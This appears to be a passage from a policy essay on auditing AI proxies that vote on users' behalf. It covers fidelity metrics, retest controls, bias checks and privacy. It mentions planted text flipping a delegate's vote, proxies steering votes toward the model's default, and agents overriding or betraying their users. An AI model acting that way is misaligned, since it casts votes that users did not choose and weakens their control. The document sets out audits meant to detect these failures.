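Lazar and Manuali worry about whether losers would accept decisions that depend on AI representatives. A majority vote is easy to understand and check, but nobody can fully inspect how a language model reaches its answer. This worry is more serious when a proxy overrides its user than when the user approves each vote. Officials can still count approved votes in the ordinary way, but after overrides, people on the losing side could say that they lost to votes nobody had chosen to cast.

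Lazar and Manuali also object that models trained to predict people's choices treat preferences as fixed. They accept that a proxy partly avoids this problem if it goes back to its user with new facts. But it still doesn't bring her into contact with people who disagree with her, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself. They would rather use language models to help citizens find and understand information than to represent them in formal decisions.

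The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposes a way to inform an electorate without predicting anyone's vote. He would choose a random sample of citizens before each election, invite them to learn about the options together, and let only those who take part vote. Ingham and Wiens find no selection bias in this plan if everyone in the sample takes part. Brennan's version adds a test at the end, which brings the bias back because partisans may study harder for it. Even without the test, the lottery takes the vote away from everyone outside the sample, whereas Maria keeps her vote if a proxy informs her and then asks her.

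## How to audit whether a proxy represents its user

Before Maria lets a proxy override her, or even interrupt her with questions, she will want to know how often it correctly predicts how she would vote if informed. To find out, auditors can inform a sample of users about a measure, ask them to vote again, and check whether the proxy had predicted which users would change their minds.

### Running the audit

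The auditors first publish what they will count as an informed vote. They state which facts the briefing covers, how soon afterwards users vote, and whether users' values may change. If the proxy is supposed to keep values fixed, users should read a balanced briefing without discussing it with others. The auditors also publish the proxy's model version, its full instructions and settings, and their rule for counting refusals.

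Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for such commitments in which researchers also state how many versions they tried beforehand. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether an arbitrary number sways language models' estimates, as it does people's, using 2,430 versions of an experiment that differed in the model, the instructions and other details. Depending on the version, the models seemed to share the human bias, lack it, or have the opposite bias. Trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a company could test a hundred versions of its proxy and report only the one that happened to score best.

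Next, the proxy predicts each user's stated vote from the information it already has about them, and the auditors lock the predictions before users state their votes. The ballot measures should be new, because a model may have learned the result of an old referendum in training. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested could report what the real Korean panel had decided about the reactors, although this doesn't seem to have helped them simulate the panel.

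The proxy is now given the stated votes and casts the vote it predicts each user would cast if informed. The auditors lock these votes too. The proxy should cast them through the same software it would use in an election, because models can behave differently when a question is hypothetical. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, found that every model checked with the user less often when it carried out a task than when it judged a proposed action. The auditors should also run the proxy several times. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same questions again, between 5 and 30 percent of the answers changed, depending on the model.

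The auditors then randomly divide the users into two groups. One group reads the briefing, and the other gets nothing. After the same interval, both groups vote again, and the auditors compare these votes with the locked ones. Users shouldn't see the proxy's votes before they vote again, since they might follow or defy them. Ellis and Huang took a similar precaution by not telling participants that their later choices would be used to score the agents.

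The group without a briefing shows how many people would have changed their votes anyway. About a fifth of the answers in Park and colleagues' study changed within two weeks. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed data from about 2,000 Americans who answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. It found that 61 percent of the differences between people's answers to the same question were stable, while 39 percent were noise that changed from one occasion to the next. Without the unbriefed group, auditors would attribute all such changes, and any caused by the news, to the briefing.

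### Scoring the proxy

Suppose 1,000 users state a yes or no vote on a measure, then vote again after reading the briefing, and 200 of them switch. For now, we can treat the second votes as their informed votes. One proxy copies every user's stated vote. Another overrides the stated votes of 200 users, of whom 120 are switchers and 80 are not.

| Measure | Copies stated votes | Overrides 200 users |
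|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to stated votes | 100% | 80% |
| Fidelity to informed votes | 80% | 84% |
| Switchers caught | 0 of 200 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Overrides that are right | No overrides | 120 of 200 (60%) |

An audit should always report the score for copying alongside the proxy's own. A proxy that copies its user and ignores the evidence scores 80 percent, so a company could advertise "80 percent agreement with informed users" for a product that had never corrected a mistake.

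The second proxy starts from the same 800 correct votes, gains 120 and loses 80:

fidelity to informed votes = (800 + 120 − 80) / 1,000 = 84%.

Each right override adds a correct vote and each wrong override loses one, so overriding beats copying only if more than half of the overrides are right. This treats a wrong override and a wrong copied vote as equally bad. For users who mind a wrong override three times as much, the previous section's threshold of 75 percent applies, and this proxy should ask them or copy their votes.

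The 60 percent is also an estimate. With 200 overrides, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true figure is probably above half. If the auditors had briefed only 100 users and found that 12 of 20 overrides were right, the margin would have been about 21 points, and they couldn't have told whether the proxy was better than copying.

#### Where the overrides lead

A proxy can score well overall and still be biased towards the model's default. Suppose the model's own vote is yes, and 500 of the 1,000 users say yes at first. After the briefing, 110 users switch to yes and 90 switch to no, so 520 vote yes. The proxy correctly predicts 105 of the 110 switches to yes but only 15 of the 90 switches to no. It also wrongly predicts that 65 other users will switch to yes and 15 will switch to no.

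The proxy again makes 120 right and 80 wrong overrides, but it now casts 640 yes votes for people who would cast 520. Auditors can measure this pull as the difference between the two shares of yes votes, which is 12 percentage points here. The proxy's fidelity is still 84 percent, but the ballot measure would pass or fail by a very different margin. Auditors should report the share of switchers the proxy catches in each direction, because a proxy that catches only the people who switch to the side it favors may not be using the evidence at all.

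Auditors should also score groups separately. Suppose 700 of the users are tenants and 300 are owners. If the proxy is right in 100 of 130 overrides of tenants but in only 20 of 70 overrides of owners, then compared with copying, it raises tenants' fidelity by 10 points and lowers owners' by 10 points, so owners would do better with a proxy that copied them. Scoring by party and income would be especially useful, because Fulay and colleagues found that how far trustees departed from delegates varied most across those groups.

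### What the retest group changes

Suppose another 1,000 users vote twice without a briefing, and 100 of them switch. The auditors also know whom the proxy would have overridden in this group, because they locked its votes before dividing the users. Say it is again 200 people.

| | Switched after the briefing | Switched without a briefing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 users the proxy would override | 120 (60%) | 70 (35%) | 25 points |
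| 800 users it would leave alone | 80 (10%) | 30 (about 4%) | About 6 points |
| All 1,000 users | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 10 points |

The briefing accounts for only about 50 of the 120 switches among the people the proxy picked out, because 70 people in a similar group of 200 switched without learning anything. The proxy is still useful, because the briefing affected the people it was expected to sway much more than everyone else. If 60 percent had switched in both groups, the proxy would only have been good at spotting undecided people, and it makes more sense to ask an undecided user directly.

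These differences are averages, and a briefing can also settle people who would otherwise have wavered, so the auditors can't tell which of the 120 switched because of it. They can get better evidence by briefing the second group after its retest and holding a third vote. Someone who votes yes twice and then no after reading the briefing probably switched because of it. The auditors could also have the first group vote again later, which would give them a retest ceiling for informed votes.

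#### Predicting the overall shift

Some audits will have only totals, so they check whether the proxies predicted how far support would move. The baseline is again a prediction of no change. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments. They counted a match when they could be confident that the predicted effect was within 0.2 standard deviations of the real one, which would be 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-no vote.

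GPT-4 matched 58 of the effects. Predicting no effect every time would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The headline figure of 58 doesn't show that GPT-4's predictions contained real information about the effects. They matched 16 effects that predicting no effect missed, whereas a model whose predictions didn't depend on the experiments would be expected to match one or two of these.

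The same problem appeared when Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The simulation passed three of four tests on how the information affected people's intentions, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. The information had a larger effect on beliefs about what other people think, which shifted by 0.35 standard deviations in real participants and 0.07 in simulated ones. An audit should therefore include measures on which the briefing is likely to change many votes. By Shao and colleagues' formula, it also needs at least 540 users in each group to check a predicted shift to within 5 points on an evenly split vote.

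### Tests that need no briefing

Briefings are expensive, and auditors can find some faults by changing one thing about the proxy's task and running it again.

| Change | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the proposal but keep its meaning | Votes that depend on a phrase | Whether a stable vote is the right one |
| Reverse the proposal, so that yes means no | A habit of approving or rejecting everything | Whether the proxy knows the user's values |
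| Swap the user's party but keep her other values | Reliance on party stereotypes | Whether party should count for this user |
| Change the underlying model | Votes that come from the model and not the user | Whether models that agree are right |
| Give each user another user's predictions | Whether the proxy has learned anything personal | Whether it uses the evidence well |

In *DelegationBench*, rewording the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. An audit's rewordings should include planted text, since one false endorsement flipped Hall's shareholder delegate. Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent of agents switched sides. A proxy with a long memory could be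 open to this, because it might give a mistaken note about its user more weight than good evidence from outside.

Fulay and colleagues reversed a proposal and found that a model voted both to allow genetically modified food and to ban it. People are sometimes inconsistent in this way too, so auditors should put both versions to some real users and compare their answers with the model's.

The results of swapping the party in a user's profile are harder to interpret. Suppose Maria's proxy votes yes on the rent cap when her profile lists one party and no when it lists the other, even though the weights for tenants, flat-hunters and landlords stay the same. If she has told the proxy that she doesn't care what her party thinks about housing, the change in vote is a clear fault. But the definition of an informed vote keeps party loyalty fixed, and the party may be a good reason for a loyal user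 to vote differently. The test works best on measures on which the parties have no position.

If switching models changes the proxy's vote, at least one of the models must be wrong about the user. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Swapping predictions between users takes little effort, but researchers seldom do it. Ahn and colleagues tried it on the digital twins built by Peng and colleagues. The twins' predictions explained 4.4 percent of the differences between people's answers to the same question before the swap and almost none after it, so the twins contained some personal information, but very little. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. They also reviewed 52 empirical papers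 that used such predictions. Only six compared the predictions with each person's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate the average answer would have been.

One of their results is more encouraging for voting. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of people's stable differences from the average on a particular question, compared with less than 1 percent on 29 other questions.

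#### Changes that should alter the vote

A proxy that votes no on everything would pass most stability tests, so auditors also need cases where the vote should change. In the first table of Maria's reasons, the facts gave a weighted total of +1, including a loss of 4 for people looking for a flat. If the auditors rewrite the evidence so that the loss is 6, the total becomes −1 and her proxy should switch to no.

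*DelegationBench* shows why both kinds of test are necessary. In that study, a simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of ten language models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of cases that differed in one important feature.

### What published standards cover

Several groups have published ways to evaluate digital twins and personal agents, and each covers part of what a voting proxy needs. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gives a model a group's profile and some of the group's past answers, then asks it to predict the spread of the group's answers to a new question. It scores how accurate the predictions are, how well the model uses new context, and whether the model does equally well for different populations.

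The framework scores how well a model represents groups, and a model can get better at this while getting worse at representing individuals. Training the model behind Peng and colleagues' twins on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the real spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person's answer to each question. A proxy could therefore pass a test like CIP's and still cast Maria's vote the way her neighbour would.

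*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, defines an AI twin's fidelity by comparing its decisions with the person's own on cases the twin hasn't seen, "under comparable information". This is a good definition of fidelity to stated votes. To measure fidelity to informed votes, auditors have to give the person more information.

Other benchmarks test whether an agent stays on its user's side. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), an agent has to serve an invented user through a platform with its own aims. The 17 models tested had more trouble with the platform's requests for personal data and the user's consent rules than with the platform's ranking of options. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and adding a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses 1,764 paired scenarios to measure how faithfully an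 agent bargains for its user, including how much the user loses when the agent reveals her limits. This matters for proxies that speak in discussions.

None of these standards compares an agent's choice with what its user would choose after learning more. An audit of informed votes could use their paired scenarios and group comparisons, but it would also have to brief users and then retest them.

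### After people start using it

A proxy that passes an audit in March may vote differently in November, because its model, its sources and the ballot have all changed. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that agreement between a model and people on past questions can't rule out a systematic bias on new ones. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. A proxy with this fault would change the votes of many users whose minds the facts wouldn't have changed.

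Hullman and colleagues prefer to keep collecting some fresh human data and use it to correct the model's predictions. For each new measure, a provider could brief a random sample of 500 users and then have them vote. Suppose the proxies predict 56 percent informed support both among all users and in the sample, but only 51 percent of the sample vote yes after the briefing. The best estimate for all users is then 51 percent. This corrects the total and signals a problem with the proxies, but it doesn't identify whose votes to change.

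#### Logs and corrections

Besides the sources and instructions, the provider should log the user's stated vote, the proxy's vote and confidence, and whether the proxy consulted her. With these, auditors can recalculate most of the measures above and check whether the proxy's confidence is calibrated.

Users' corrections are a poor measure of a proxy's error rate because so few people make them, as on Habermolt. If a proxy casts 10,000 votes and users correct 50, the error rate looks like 0.5 percent. But if the provider asks users about 200 randomly chosen votes and 30 are wrong, the rate is about 15 percent, give or take 5. The sample has to be random because picking out the riskiest actions, as Habermolt's weekly email does, is a good way to find mistakes but would exaggerate how common they are.

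Low and colleagues suggest giving users two buttons, one for "my agent got this wrong" and one for "I have changed my mind". A voting proxy could offer a third, for "I didn't know that", because a correction that follows new information is evidence about the user's informed vote.

#### Access for outsiders

Auditors who depend on the provider for their data can't be sure it has given them everything. Auditors need to be able to run the current version of the proxy themselves, and to open test accounts that the provider can't recognise, so that it can't treat those accounts better than ordinary users' accounts.

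Providers have little legal reason to agree to an audit. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that companies selling AI services generally don't accept the duties of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another person's interest. *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026), from the Loyal Agents Initiative at Stanford, reports that none of the consumer terms it surveyed expressly accept a duty of loyalty. The initiative proposes that developers write such duties into their contracts and publish scenarios that anyone can rerun to check compliance. The duties include loyalty, care, obedience, disclosure and asking for confirmation where the law requires it. For a voting proxy, a contract could also promise access for auditors and set a minimum share of overrides that must be right.

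#### Privacy and the secret ballot

An audit requires a log that is also a detailed record of a person's politics. Auditors can avoid some of the privacy risk by using invented users for the consistency tests. The main audit needs real volunteers, though, because an invented user can't read a briefing and change her mind. The volunteers can cast practice votes on real measures before the election. This keeps their actual ballots secret, but a practice vote is still a strong hint of how someone will vote, so auditors should delete names and publish no figures for very small groups.

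Sometimes auditors will want to know whether people's real votes matched the proxy's recommendations. They could use an old survey technique called *randomised response*. Each user privately tosses a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully whether her vote matched. On tails, she tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. No single answer proves how anyone voted, but the auditors can still work out the total. If the true rate is *a*, then

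share answering yes = 0.5*a* + 0.25.

If 67 percent answer yes, the true rate is about 84 percent. Because of the added randomness, the auditors need six or seven times as many people for the same precision. Users also have to trust the method enough to answer honestly.

### If the briefing is wrong

One objection is that the audit measures how users vote after a particular briefing, not how they would vote if fully informed. The briefing may contain errors, leave out an important fact or favour a side. If the briefing and the proxy both rely on the same mistaken forecast about rents, the proxy will get credit for predicting that users will believe the forecast.

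The best reply is to require agreement across several standards. The auditors could commission two briefings from teams that don't see each other's work, and randomly assign each user to one of them. If 60 percent of the proxy's overrides are right with the first briefing and 58 percent with the second, the result doesn't depend much on who wrote the briefing. If the second figure is 40 percent, the proxy is better than copying by one standard and worse by the other, and the auditors should report that it has not passed.

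Auditors can also use the other methods of estimating informed votes if they adapt them. The correct-voting formula would have to score a measure's effects on the things a user cares about, not her opinion of the measure. Statistical simulation can check only the vote total, not individual votes. In comparing simulation with a deliberative poll, Sturgis also found that information substantially shifted collective opinion on a significant minority of issues. Those are the issues on which to test a proxy, because copying users' current opinions is least accurate there.

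Different ways of informing people don't always have the same effect. In *DeliberationBench*, people who discussed questions from America in One Room with a language model ended up slightly further apart, while participants in the original event had moved slightly closer together. If a chatbot briefing supports a proxy's override but a deliberative poll contradicts it, both methods may be sound, and the user's informed vote may depend on how she learns the facts. By the definition in the first section, she then has a range of informed votes, and the proxy has no basis for an override.

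Requiring agreement means that the auditors score the proxy mostly on people whose informed votes are easy to establish, and the proxy may do worse on the rest. The auditors should report how many users they excluded for lack of agreement. Agreement also doesn't prove that the yardsticks are right, since two careful teams may rely on the same flawed study. Auditors can check some forecasts a few years later, when the city knows how many flats its owners withdrew. The results come too late for the vote, but they show which sources to rely on in the next briefing.
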